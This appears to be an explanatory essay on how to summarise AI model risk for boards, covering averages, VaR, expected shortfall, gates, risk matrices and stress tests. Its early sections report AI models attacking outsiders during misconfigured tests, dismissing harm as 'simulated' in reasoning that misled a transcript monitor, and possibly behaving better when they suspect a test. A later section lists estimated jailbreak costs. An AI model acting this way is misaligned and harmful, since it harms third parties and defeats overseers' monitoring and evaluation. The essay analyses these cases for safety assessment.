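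Anthropic had described milder forms of both biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier system cards, but it was surprised by how severe they could be. Tests can measure that severity only in the situations they include. The company has since added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, and is working on much longer tasks and tasks that involve several models. It expects that other gaps remain.

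### Whether the model recognised a test

In the incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and then acted as though this made harmful actions acceptable. This is nearly the opposite of the usual worry about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The usual worry is that the model will behave better in tests than in real use, which would make its score misleadingly good.

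Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with the evidence changed. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's study of its own incident, reports a similar pattern in simulations. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. An honest mistake about being in a test therefore can't fully explain its behaviour.

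Evaluation awareness could still have made the model look safer in the original audit than it was. IST reports that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves at some rate r otherwise. The audit would then measure 0.71r, so the true rate would be about 1.4 times the measured one. That error is too small to hide a common failure, but the calculation assumes that suspicion is equally likely in every scenario. If a model is most suspicious in the most dangerous scenarios, which tend to look the most contrived, the audit could miss nearly all of the serious misbehaviour.

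Awareness of being tested matters more for judging the newer models. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in about a third of the simulated hacking exercises, and only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise a test. The newer models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and did less harm when they reached that conclusion, which supports Anthropic's training explanation. But this evidence can't settle the disagreement, because every run was a simulation.

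Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model suspects it is in a simulation. This seems right, because a model that attacks whenever it thinks it is in a simulation will sometimes mistake reality for one. Evaluation awareness weakens good scores more than bad ones, because good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised is little evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

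The best-supported of the three explanations is that the tests left out the situation in which the incidents occurred. Averaging probably contributed by making a small decline look unimportant. Models may also recognize when they are being tested, which is still a reason to doubt good results, including the recent improvement.

### Explanations that mislead the judge

Mythos 5's written reasoning also misled a monitor that reviews transcripts afterward. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, this monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning repeatedly described everything as simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

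A judge model that scores an audit could make the same mistake and give a transcript a good score because of a bad argument in it. Anthropic's staff checked individual scores from the later test of biased reasoning, and the scores seemed well calibrated. But that judge had instructions to look for exactly this fault, and a judge in a broader audit might not.

Another safeguard, which blocks dangerous actions as a model works, would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. The after-the-fact monitor would have caught the research model's incident, mainly because the model wrote about the harm it had caused. Each of these three incidents would thus have triggered at least one of the two safeguards. The average blocking rate of 43% does not show that each safeguard nearly failed in a different incident.

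Anthropic also found that the filters on one of its public models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is asking the model to carry out an attack.

### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on a structured safety argument with eight main claims, not on an average of test results. One claim is that severe, unknown misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely. Another is that the expected harm from severe misalignment confined to certain contexts is low. Anthropic lists as a limitation that such context-specific misalignment may be harder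 to find and more harmful than the company expects.

Because a verbal scale is coarse, a director who saw only "very low" in April missed a rise that Anthropic had already reported with the words "but higher than for previous models". The rating also covers less than it appears to. The April update was about actions that could make a later catastrophe more likely, such as a model tampering with safety research or copying itself out of the company. None of its six main pathways was an attack on outsiders during a badly configured test. The incidents therefore show that the rating gave readers little information about other kinds of harm, but they don't prove that "very low" was wrong for the risks it covered.

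Anthropic's understanding of the incidents was also still changing when the new rating came out. On 30 July it described them as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributed them to both weak operational security and misaligned behaviour. By September Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

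Outside scrutiny of the rating was limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. METR has since obtained access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation of the four incidents.

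None of this amounts to concealment. The commentator thezvi, who was at first sceptical of such reports, now credits the company in *Anthropic Risk Report* with revealing alarming facts it didn't have to disclose. However, the August report is 186 pages long, and many more people will see the "low" risk rating than will read the whole report.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Järviniemi and colleagues found similar faults in models from other companies, though they were most prominent in Mythos 5. OpenAI's newer models haven't shown the improvement that Anthropic reports. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests run before the model's public release, with every action simulated and its cyber safeguards off. GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved in only one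 of 35 runs in AISI's July tests, so a company that relied on that record when it upgraded to GPT-6 Astra would have been using evidence about a safer model. AISI reported this kind of behaviour as a separate result, so good scores elsewhere couldn't offset it.

AISI's examples of recent real incidents come from its own tests and from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The absence of Google DeepMind is only weak evidence that its models behave better, because a list of disclosures depends on who has searched and what they chose to publish. Anthropic had four incidents in its own records, one of them from January, but began looking only after OpenAI disclosed its own.

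## What a summary must keep for a decision to come out right

A summary can safely leave out information that wouldn't change what anyone does. For example, a director who would keep a fraud model running whether it misses 40 or 45 frauds in 1,000 doesn't need the exact figure. Information is decision-relevant if having it could change the best action. A summary keeps this information if the best action given the summary is the same as the best action given everything the organisation knows.

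### The three portfolios as a decision

Portfolios A, B and C all have an average yearly failure chance of 1% per model. Suppose each model that fails costs £1 million, but losing all 20 at once costs £200 million because nothing is left to take over their work. In B, the shared fault is in the base model. The board has three options:

- continue ordinary monitoring at no extra cost
- move half the models to a second base model for £500,000 a year
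- withdraw the riskiest model, which gives up £100,000 a year of useful work

The second base model also has a 1% chance of a fault, independent of the first. The table gives the expected yearly cost of each action in millions of pounds.

| Action | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary monitoring | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Second base model | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Withdraw one model | 0.29 | 2.10 | 0.10 | 0.83 |

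The best action is monitoring for portfolio A, buying a second base model for B and withdrawing a model for C. A board that sees only the 1% average, and thinks the three portfolios equally likely, has to choose by the last column, so it always buys the second base model, at an expected cost of £0.71 million. A board that could tell the portfolios apart would pay £0.34 million on average. Relying on the average therefore costs the first board about £0.37 million a year more than necessary, and a summary that kept all the information relevant to the decision would eliminate that extra cost.

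### Comparing two sources of information

Statisticians can also compare sources of information without choosing a decision first. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, took up an idea from three earlier theorists and called one source more informative than another if it allows results at least as good in every possible decision. A second condition, which is easier to check, is that someone with the first source can imitate the other by discarding detail or adding random noise, without collecting more data. Blackwell proved that this condition always makes the first source more informative, but could prove the converse only when the world has two possible states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, dealt with the general case.

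Anyone who has 20 risk scores can calculate their average, but the average isn't enough to recover the scores. The scores are therefore at least as informative as the average for any decision. This result assumes a reader who can use all the information perfectly, without spending time or effort. Directors can't do that, so it doesn't follow that they should read all 20 scores.

Many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way. Suppose one report gives the worst model's score, which separates C from A and B, and another shows whether the models share a fault, which separates B from A and C. With the costs above, the board pays £0.37 million on average with the second report and £0.51 million with the first. If losing all 20 models cost only £20 million, the first report would be better, at £0.17 million instead of £0.20 million. Neither report is more informative in Blackwell's sense, so the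 board has to know the costs before it can choose between them.

De Heide (2026), in *Statistical reduction before the target is known*, works out how much a summary can leave out if it has to serve every later decision. It loses nothing only if it is "sufficient", meaning that the full data give no more information about the unknown quantity than the summary does. For a coin of unknown bias, the number of heads in ten tosses is sufficient, because the order of the tosses gives no further information about the bias. But if every possible record supports a different conclusion, a summary that serves every decision can only relabel the records, not shorten them. Coarser summaries are possible when the range of decisions is limited.

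Testing also takes more data if nobody knows in advance which question it must answer. De Heide considers several unknowns that each require a yes-or-no answer, where data on one give no information about the others. If someone will ask about one of 20 such unknowns only after testing ends, the tester needs on average exactly 20 times as much data as for one. Tests on real AI models would usually overlap, which should reduce the amount of data needed.

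### Why one scale of risk isn't enough

In this example, a single number could be enough for the board if it were a code for an action. The risk team could write 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C, and a director who knew the code would always choose correctly. Problems arise when directors read the number as an amount of risk and act according to how high it is.

For A, B and C alone, even a score could work if it put A lowest, C in the middle and B highest, with cut-offs between them. It stops working when we add two more portfolios, each with one bad model that carries all the risk and 19 that never fail.

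| Portfolio | Chance of the severe loss | Size of the loss | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.5% | £100 million | Withdraw one model |
| B | 1% | £200 million | Buy a second base model |
| E | 2% | £400 million | Withdraw one model |

Compared with B, the loss in D is half as likely and half as large, and the loss in E is twice as likely and twice as large. Any sensible measure of risk will therefore score B between D and E. But D and E need the same action and B needs a different one, so if each action is assigned a single range of scores, at least one of the three will get the wrong action.

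A single scale works much better for what economists call monotone decisions, in which states and actions are both ordered and higher actions are worth more in higher states (Cheng and Kim, 2024, *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*). Deciding how much cash to hold against losses is roughly monotone, since a riskier portfolio generally calls for a larger reserve. Choosing between adding a second base model and withdrawing a model is not, because neither action is a larger amount of the other.

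*Bins* (Whitmeyer, 2026) studies the best way to summarise information with a limited number of messages. A summary passes the paper's test if no other summary with the same number of messages would be at least as good for every decision and better for some. If the possible beliefs are spread out smoothly, the summaries that pass divide cases into broad groups, as if for the most important decision, and then make finer distinctions within each group. A risk report could similarly show first whether the board needs to act, and then whether the problem is one model or a shared fault.

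On a single risk scale, grouping portfolios means dividing the scale into intervals, such as green, amber and red. Someone who starts with such a scale may therefore never notice the other ways to group portfolios.

The same problem can begin with a single test result. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) accepts that a pass–fail label is useful when it measures something stable and the decision rule suits it. But a "fail" may mean that the model lacked the ability, a tool broke, or the instructions conflicted, and each cause needs a different repair. In a small pilot with 54 outputs, no set-up of the AI judges recognised more than two of the eleven partial successes that Reynolds had marked, and a risk team can't recover distinctions that the judges missed.

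### Combine the models before the years

The average in portfolio B fails partly because of the order in which the risk team combines the data. Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi (2013) study this problem for an economy of firms in *An Axiomatic Approach to Systemic Risk*. They start from a table with a row for each firm and a column for each possible scenario. Each cell holds the firm's loss in that scenario. A systemic risk measure turns the table into one number.

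Three of their axioms carry over from measures of a single firm's risk: monotonicity, positive homogeneity (scaling the losses scales the risk) and convexity (mixing two economies never adds risk), which they state in two forms. They add two more:

- A loss of one unit by every firm in every scenario has a risk equal to the number of firms.
- Preferences are consistent. If a regulator considers one economy's pattern of losses at least as bad as another's in every scenario, the first economy can't have the lower risk overall.

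Every measure that meets these axioms splits into two parts:

ρ(X) = ρ₀(Λ(X₁), Λ(X₂), …, Λ(Xₙ))

Here X₁ to Xₙ are the columns. The aggregation function Λ combines the firms' losses within each scenario, and the base risk measure ρ₀, such as expected shortfall, combines the resulting totals across scenarios.

According to Columbia Business School's *Unraveling Systemic Risk*, Moallemi considers the framework suitable for any system in which many agents create risk together. For a portfolio of AI models, the rows would be models and the columns possible years. The columns make the differences between A, B and C easy to see. Out of 100 possible years, A has about 82 with no failures and 18 with at least one, usually just one. B has one year with 20 failures, and C has 20 years with one failure each.

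A typical board report summarises each row first, so it no longer shows which failures happen in the same year. Summarising the columns first doesn't help if both steps are averages, because the result is the same 1%. The risk team also has to choose a function that treats 20 failures in one year differently from 20 failures in separate years.

Chen and colleagues point out that two common summary functions don't distinguish a large loss at one firm from the same total loss spread across many firms. One of them, the plain sum, also lets one firm's profits cancel another's losses, although a regulator usually can't take money from the profitable firm to rescue the other.

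The scaling and mixing axioms together imply that a joint loss never counts for more than the sum of its parts. Twenty simultaneous failures worth £1 million each can therefore count for at most £20 million, but the board puts the damage at £200 million. To reflect that, the risk team could enter £10 million per model in the year when all 20 fail. Alternatively, it could drop the scaling axiom, since Chen and colleagues say that a similar split still holds without it. It could then use, for example, the square of the number of failures, which gives 1 for a single failure and 400 for 20.

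The assumption of consistent preferences is also stronger than it seems. Suppose a bank would rather lose its chatbot than its fraud model in an ordinary year, but would prefer the reverse in a year when its branches are closed and customers depend on the chatbot. Its preference then depends on the scenario, so no measure of this form represents it unless the loss figures already reflect the difference between scenarios.

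The theorem is compatible with reporting one number, since every measure it describes produces one. Chen and colleagues also show how to divide that number among the firms so that no group receives more risk than it would have alone. A board could use this breakdown to find the bad model in C, but only after somebody has built the table of joint losses.

### Rankings and Arrow's theorem

A board may also want to rank several portfolios or vendors. Economists have studied a similar problem in elections, where many voters' rankings have to become one. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat AI models as candidates and the tasks in a benchmark as voters. They apply a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which here means that no rule using only rankings can meet four conditions at once:

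- No single task decides every comparison.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.
- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.

The third condition usually fails. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, three models compete on nine tasks, and a model scores a win each time it beats another on a task. The first two models tie with ten wins each, and the third has seven. When a fourth model enters, the original three keep the same order on every task, but the second now has 19 wins and the first has 16, because the second beats the fourth on all nine tasks and the first beats it on only six.

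Arrow's theorem applies to benchmarks that combine rankings but not to those that average numerical scores, so Zhang and Hardt tested both kinds by experiment. They measured a benchmark's diversity by how much its tasks disagree about the ranking of models, and its sensitivity by how far they could shift the overall ranking with irrelevant changes. They randomised some of the answer labels in seven benchmarks that average scores and added weaker models to eleven that use rankings. More diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.96 in the first group and 0.61 in the second. In the diverse OpenLLM benchmark, random labels could reverse the order of 54% of model pairs, compared with 11% in GLUE, whose tasks are more alike.

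These are worst cases, since the search looked for the most damaging change and could randomise about 99% of a task's labels. In a benchmark that averages scores, random labels shrink the gaps between models on that task, which has the same effect on the ranking as giving the task less weight. Much of the finding for these benchmarks is therefore that weights matter more when tasks disagree. This is still a useful warning for index makers, because a broad index depends more on the weights they choose.

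Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, reply that real benchmarks don't produce every possible combination of rankings. They treat measures such as accuracy and speed as voters and compare models in pairs by majority vote. This can produce a cycle. On a test of formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. But there is no cycle if the models can be arranged in a line so that, on every measure, the rankings fall steadily in both directions from the top model. That held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures tested, or 41%.

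A bank can still track its own summary score. If the score uses fixed scales, adding a competitor's portfolio to the comparison can't change it. The problem affects published rankings and any internal report that scores portfolios relative to one another.

### Coloured grids

Many organisations summarise risks with a risk matrix, a grid that turns ratings for likelihood and severity into a colour or priority. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) reports that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). They can also rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

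Suppose a bank rates a failure's likelihood as high if it is above 50%, and its loss as high if it is above £50 million. The bank marks the failure red if both are high, amber if only one is, and green if neither is.

| Failure | Chance in a year | Loss | Colour | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to customers | 65% | £10 million | Amber | £6.5 million |
| Mispriced loans | 40% | £35 million | Green | £14 million |
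| Leaked customer data | 10% | £65 million | Amber | £6.5 million |

The green risk has more than twice the expected loss of either amber one. A board especially worried about large losses might reasonably put the data leak first, but it has little reason to put wrong answers ahead of mispriced loans. Cox warns that a matrix can do worse than a random ranking when likelihood falls as severity rises, as it does here. AI systems may often follow this pattern, since their mild mistakes tend to be much more common than their disastrous ones.

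Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who examined Cox's warning using data on infections from tainted blood, still think a matrix can be useful for starting a discussion and separating high risks from low ones. But in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two online experiments with 2,699 people in total and found that people didn't always understand a matrix better than a written description. When the scales rose in unequal steps, people understood the matrix better if its labels rose by multiples. The experiments didn't test whether directors decide better with one score or with a dashboard.

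### The case for one number

Decision theory seems to support using a single number to summarize risk. In the standard theory, a consistent decision-maker chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average value of its possible outcomes. This single number can account for severe losses, joint failures and anything else the decision-maker cares about.

But expected utility is calculated for each action, so a board with three options needs three numbers for each portfolio, as in the table of costs. Calculating them also requires information about joint failures, which an average of risk scores leaves out. The risk team could do the calculation and report only the best action. That would work well if the team knew exactly how the board values each outcome. In portfolio B, however, a second base model is worth buying only if losing all 20 models would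 cost more than about £70 million. If directors never see that figure, the risk team has made a judgement that the directors should probably make.

The argument from limited attention has better evidence. Whitmeyer cites experiments in which people classified things less accurately when they had to distinguish more categories, and notes that people must learn and remember what even a rarely used category means. This is a good reason to keep a report short. But "monitor", "withdraw one model" and "add a second base model" are only three messages, the same number as a traffic light has. A board that can cope with a traffic light can probably cope with these messages, which would have led to the right decision for A, B and C.

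A single number can also make people accountable, because directors can ask a manager why it went up. For this to work, the number has to improve when the manager does the right thing. If the manager of portfolio B spends £500,000 on a second base model, the yearly chance of losing all 20 models falls from 1% to 0.01%. But each model still has a 1% chance of failing, so the average doesn't change and the money appears to have been wasted.

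A summary score also needs a limit that commits somebody to act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one company's framework that scores each model from 1 to 5 by its worst result on a set of criteria. The company scored risks before and after its safety measures, but the evaluation found no stated maximum for the later score. It gave the company 3% for setting a risk tolerance. The evaluation publishes its own marks and weights for each criterion, so outsiders can hold a company to account for a particular weakness as well as for its total.

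The last argument is that a long dashboard makes selective reading easy. If 20 independent indicators each have a 5% chance of improving noticeably through luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, and a manager can highlight that one. BP's managers had figures on chemical releases as well as injuries at Texas City, and they chose to celebrate the injury rate.

Adjustable dashboards make this easier. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) lets its users decide how much a model's capability should count against it:

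score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

The dashboard combines a model's safety score with its capability, which lowers the result, using a weight w from 0 to 1 that the user sets. Suppose one model has a safety score of 90 and a capability of 60, and another has 70 and 30. The first model scores higher when w is below about 0.31, and the second scores higher above that. A buyer who already prefers one of them can therefore adjust w until that model wins. The dashboard's worst-case setting takes the lowest score for each test item but then averages these scores across a group of items, so a group with one item at 0 and 49 at 100 still scores 98.

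A single number is open to the same abuse, because someone has to choose its formula. JPMorgan's investment office halved its reported VaR by changing the model while its positions grew. An organisation can reduce both kinds of selective reading by fixing a short list of figures in advance, with a limit and a required response for each, and showing the board any later change to the list or the formulas.

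## Aggregation rules compared on the same three portfolios

An organisation can use the three portfolios to test which figures belong on a short, fixed list. Each portfolio has 20 models whose average chance of severe failure is 1% a year. In A the models fail independently, in B one shared fault stops all 20, and in C one model carries all the risk.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk per model | 1% | 1% | 1% |
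| Worst model | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| Chance of at least one failure | 18.2% | 1% | 20% |
| 95% VaR, in failures | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 99% VaR, in failures | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 97.5% ES, in failures | 1.7 | 8 | 1 |
| Chance of five or more failures | About 1 in 730,000 | 1% | 0 |

The first two rows come straight from the models' separate scores. The others depend on how many models fail in the same year. For A, the binomial formula gives the chance of exactly k failures among 20 independent models:

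P(k) = (number of ways to choose k models from 20) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(20 − k)

No model fails in 81.8% of years, one fails in 16.5%, two fail in 1.6%, and three or more fail in 0.1%. At most one model fails in 98.3% of years, so the 95% VaR is 1 and the 99% VaR is 2. The ES is the average number of failures in the worst 2.5% of years. These are the 1.69% with two or more failures, which average 2.06, and another 0.81% with one failure, so the ES is (1.69 × 2.06 + 0.81 × 1) / 2.5 = 1.7.

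In B, nothing fails in 99% of years, so the VaR is zero at both levels. The worst 2.5% of years include the 1% in which all 20 models fail, so the ES is (1 × 20 + 1.5 × 0) / 2.5 = 8. In C, the bad model fails in 20% of years, so every year in the tail has exactly one failure.

### What each rule keeps

Calculating the average requires only one figure per model, however the models are linked. This makes it useful for budgeting if 20 failures cost 20 times as much as one, but the average is the same for all three portfolios.

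The worst-model rule uses the same data, flags portfolio C, and identifies the model for the board to look at. It can't flag portfolio B, because every model there is equally good. It is also sensitive to luck, like AILuminate's old lowest-grade rule.

Portfolio B ranks as by far the safest on the chance of at least one failure, because a shared fault concentrates all its failures in a few years. That ranking is right for a bank that would lose its licence after any single failure, but wrong for the bank in the earlier example, which loses £1 million from one failure and £200 million if all 20 models fail together.

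VaR ranks B safest at both levels, but B's VaR jumps from 0 to 20 at any level above 99%. B's 99% VaR makes the same jump if the estimated chance of the shared fault rises from 1% to 1.01%. Two competent risk teams could therefore report 99% VaRs of 0 and 20 for the same portfolio, and nobody could estimate the chance of such a rare fault precisely enough to tell which was right.

ES flags B as risky but ranks C safest, since C never has more than one failure in a year. The chance of five or more failures also flags B and misses the risk in C. This measure is easier to explain to a director than ES, but somebody has to choose the threshold of five, and a fault that always stops exactly four models would never count.

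The worst-model figure and the ES together distinguish the portfolios much better than any one figure does. They are 1% and 1.7 for A, 1% and 8 for B, and 20% and 1 for C, so a board that sees both can tell that C has one bad model and B has a shared fault.

Every rule that counts joint failures requires an estimate of how often failures coincide, and past records may not provide one. Over ten years, A and C would each have two failures on average, but there is a 90% chance that B would have none. A risk team that relied on a record with no failures for B would put B first under every rule in the table. The estimate of a 1% chance of a shared fault has to come from another source, such as an engineer's judgement about the base model.

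### When the owner of B does the right thing

The average and most of the other figures don't improve when the owner of B moves ten of the models to a second base model. If each base model has an independent 1% chance of a fault each year, exactly one group of ten fails in 1.98% of years and both groups fail in 0.01%.

| Figure | B now | B with a second base model |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk per model | 1% | 1% |
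| Worst model | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1% | 1.99% |
| 95% VaR, in failures | 0 | 0 |
| 99% VaR, in failures | 0 | 10 |
| 97.5% ES, in failures | 8 | 8 |
| Chance of five or more failures | 1% | 1.99% |
| Chance that all 20 fail | 1% | 0.01% |
| 97.5% ES, in money | £80 million | £8.7 million |

None of the seven original figures improves, and three get worse. ES stays at 8 because all the failures, before and after, fall within the worst 2.5% of years. ES is then just the expected number of failures divided by 2.5%, so it hides the same differences as the average.

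The last two rows do show the improvement. The ES in money falls by almost 90% because it counts the loss of all 20 models as £200 million and the loss of ten as £10 million. Choosing between VaR and ES therefore matters less here than choosing what to measure.

### Gates

A gate is a minimum requirement that a portfolio must meet regardless of its other scores. The bank could set two gates, requiring that no model have more than a 5% yearly chance of severe failure and that no single component be able to stop more than ten models. C fails the first gate, B fails the second, and A passes both. Knowing which gate a portfolio failed also helps the bank find a remedy. B, for example, passes once half its models have moved to the second base model.

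AI companies use gates to decide whether to release models. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced the first model to reach the Critical threshold, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws. Excellent results in other areas could not have removed the requirement for stronger safeguards.

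People still have to judge whether a model passes. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject their recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. "Sufficiently minimised" isn't a number, so two careful groups could disagree about the same evidence. Such judgements don't always favour release. Later in September, the company cancelled the release of a new model, the Otago Daily Times reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

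Gates don't measure the risk left in a portfolio that passes. Twenty independent models, each with a 4.9% yearly chance of severe failure, would all pass the bank's first gate. At least one would fail in 63% of years, compared with 20% for portfolio C, which doesn't pass. Two base models with ten products each would pass the second gate even if both ran in the same data centre, unless somebody had counted the data centre as a component.

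Adding gates to cover such cases creates false alarms. If a sound model has a 1% chance of failing any one gate by bad luck, and the results are independent, a portfolio of 20 sound models has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm with one gate per model and an 87% chance with ten. Staff who see a false alarm almost every time will probably start to approve exceptions without much thought.

The bank could choose to act only when a model fails the same gate twice. This cuts the chance of a false alarm with ten gates to about 2%, but a test that catches a real fault 90% of the time would catch it twice in a row only 81% of the time. A bank might accept that for spelling mistakes but not for leaks of customer data. It is probably better to have a few gates for failures the bank would never accept than a gate for each thing it can measure.

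### Ranking by the weakest model

The worst-model rule makes most sense when somebody is looking for the worst model. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, used this reasoning for a public leaderboard it launched on 29 July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so the overall security of the available models depends heavily on the weakest.

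FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and ranked them from least to most secure. It estimated how much an attacker using its automated tools would have to spend to find a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards. A method counts as reliable if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical or cyber attacks.

| Model | Estimated cost of breaking its safeguards |
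|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,000 (no reliable method found) |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,000 (no reliable method found) |

If we count the two strongest models at $14,000 each, the average is roughly $7,000. An attacker who can choose among the four needs less than a hundredth of that, so for a company that lets customers reach all four, $58 is a much better estimate of the cost of an attack than the average.

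The minimum depends on how finely the testers divide the results. The $58 method worked in every domain, but breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain alone cost only $24. Adding domains can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so a minimum over three domains isn't comparable with a minimum over thirty.

The cost of breaking a model also doesn't measure how much harm the broken model could do. A less capable model that is cheap to break may be less dangerous than a very capable one that costs more to break. And if a bank's models fail by accident, nobody is picking out the weakest one, so there is no special reason to use it to represent the rest.

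FAR.AI cautions that a figure above $14,000 means the two models withstood the attacks in this test, not that they are safe. The estimates assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models, expertise multiplied the number of successful methods by about ten. The figures also measure how hard a method is to find with FAR.AI's tools, and aren't market prices.

Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published a gate, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires protection against known attacks that other developers already defend against in their own products. A model that fails could have been better protected with existing methods, so a fail is strong evidence of a problem. A pass is much weaker evidence of safety, because the standard can't require protection against new kinds of attack that no developer defends against yet.

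### Asking what happens if the base model fails

All the figures for B depend on somebody having listed the shared fault and given it a probability. A stress scenario still requires somebody to list the fault, but it doesn't need a probability. The bank assumes that the base model has failed, then works out which of the 20 models stop, what work people could do by hand, and how long a replacement would take. For B, all 20 models stop and the bank loses £200 million.

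Scenarios suit AI failures that have no past cases to count. But without a probability, a board can't tell whether a scenario justifies spending £500,000 a year or nothing. A risk team can also invent terrible scenarios indefinitely. Scenarios work best for comparing remedies. The bank can rerun this one with the second base model in place and see the loss fall from £200 million to £10 million.

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to start AI-specific stress tests of this kind, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). The committee had found that neither ran such tests for cyber attacks or market shocks. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026), it also found no progress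 on designating a major cloud or AI provider under a 2024 regime for critical suppliers.

In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see". She agreed that AI has broad and probably long-term implications for the financial system. A national stress test could reveal that many banks depend on the same base model, which no single bank can see. But a bank can test its own portfolio without waiting for a national test.

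### Starting from ruin

An ordinary stress test starts with a cause and works out the damage it would do. ICAEW's *What is reverse stress testing* explains that in a reverse stress test, the organisation first defines an outcome, such as the point at which its business plan stops being viable, and then looks for what could cause it. A reverse test can consider several problems at once, whereas an ordinary test might change one thing at a time.

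British banks already have to do this for their business as a whole. Under the PRA Rulebook's *Reverse Stress Testing* chapter, a bank must identify circumstances that would make its business plan unviable and assess how likely they are. If the risk exceeds its stated risk appetite, the bank must take measures to prevent or reduce it. Guidance in the Rulebook also suggests considering the failure of one or more major counterparties. It seems natural for a bank that runs 20 products on one company's base model to consider that company's failure too.

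Suppose the bank in the example could not survive a loss of £150 million. Nineteen separate failures would cost only £19 million, so only a failure of all 20 models together could ruin the bank. Staff then ask what all 20 have in common. They may find the base model, but also a login service, a data feed or a single engineer who approves every update.

The exercise is useful for portfolio A too. If its models are independent, the chance of losing all 20 in a year is 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody should be that sure of independence. A 1-in-1,000 chance that A has an undiscovered shared fault like B's would raise the yearly chance of total loss to at least 1 in 100,000. Nearly all of A's risk of total loss would then come from the possibility that the bank's description of A is wrong.

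An AI company could start from harm to the public instead of its own survival. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a California law defines as "catastrophic", and Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from one incident. Staff could imagine an incident of that size and ask which combination of model behaviour, access and failed safeguards would have allowed it.

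In a reverse test, participants can find only causes they can imagine, and they may have built the system themselves. They also usually estimate likelihood by judgement. Still, people explaining an imagined disaster will probably look in different places from people checking a list of known risks.

### Dividing the tail among the models

If a board uses ES, it can ask how much each model contributes. A model's contribution is its average loss over the years that make up the portfolio's worst 2.5%. The contributions add up to the portfolio's ES.

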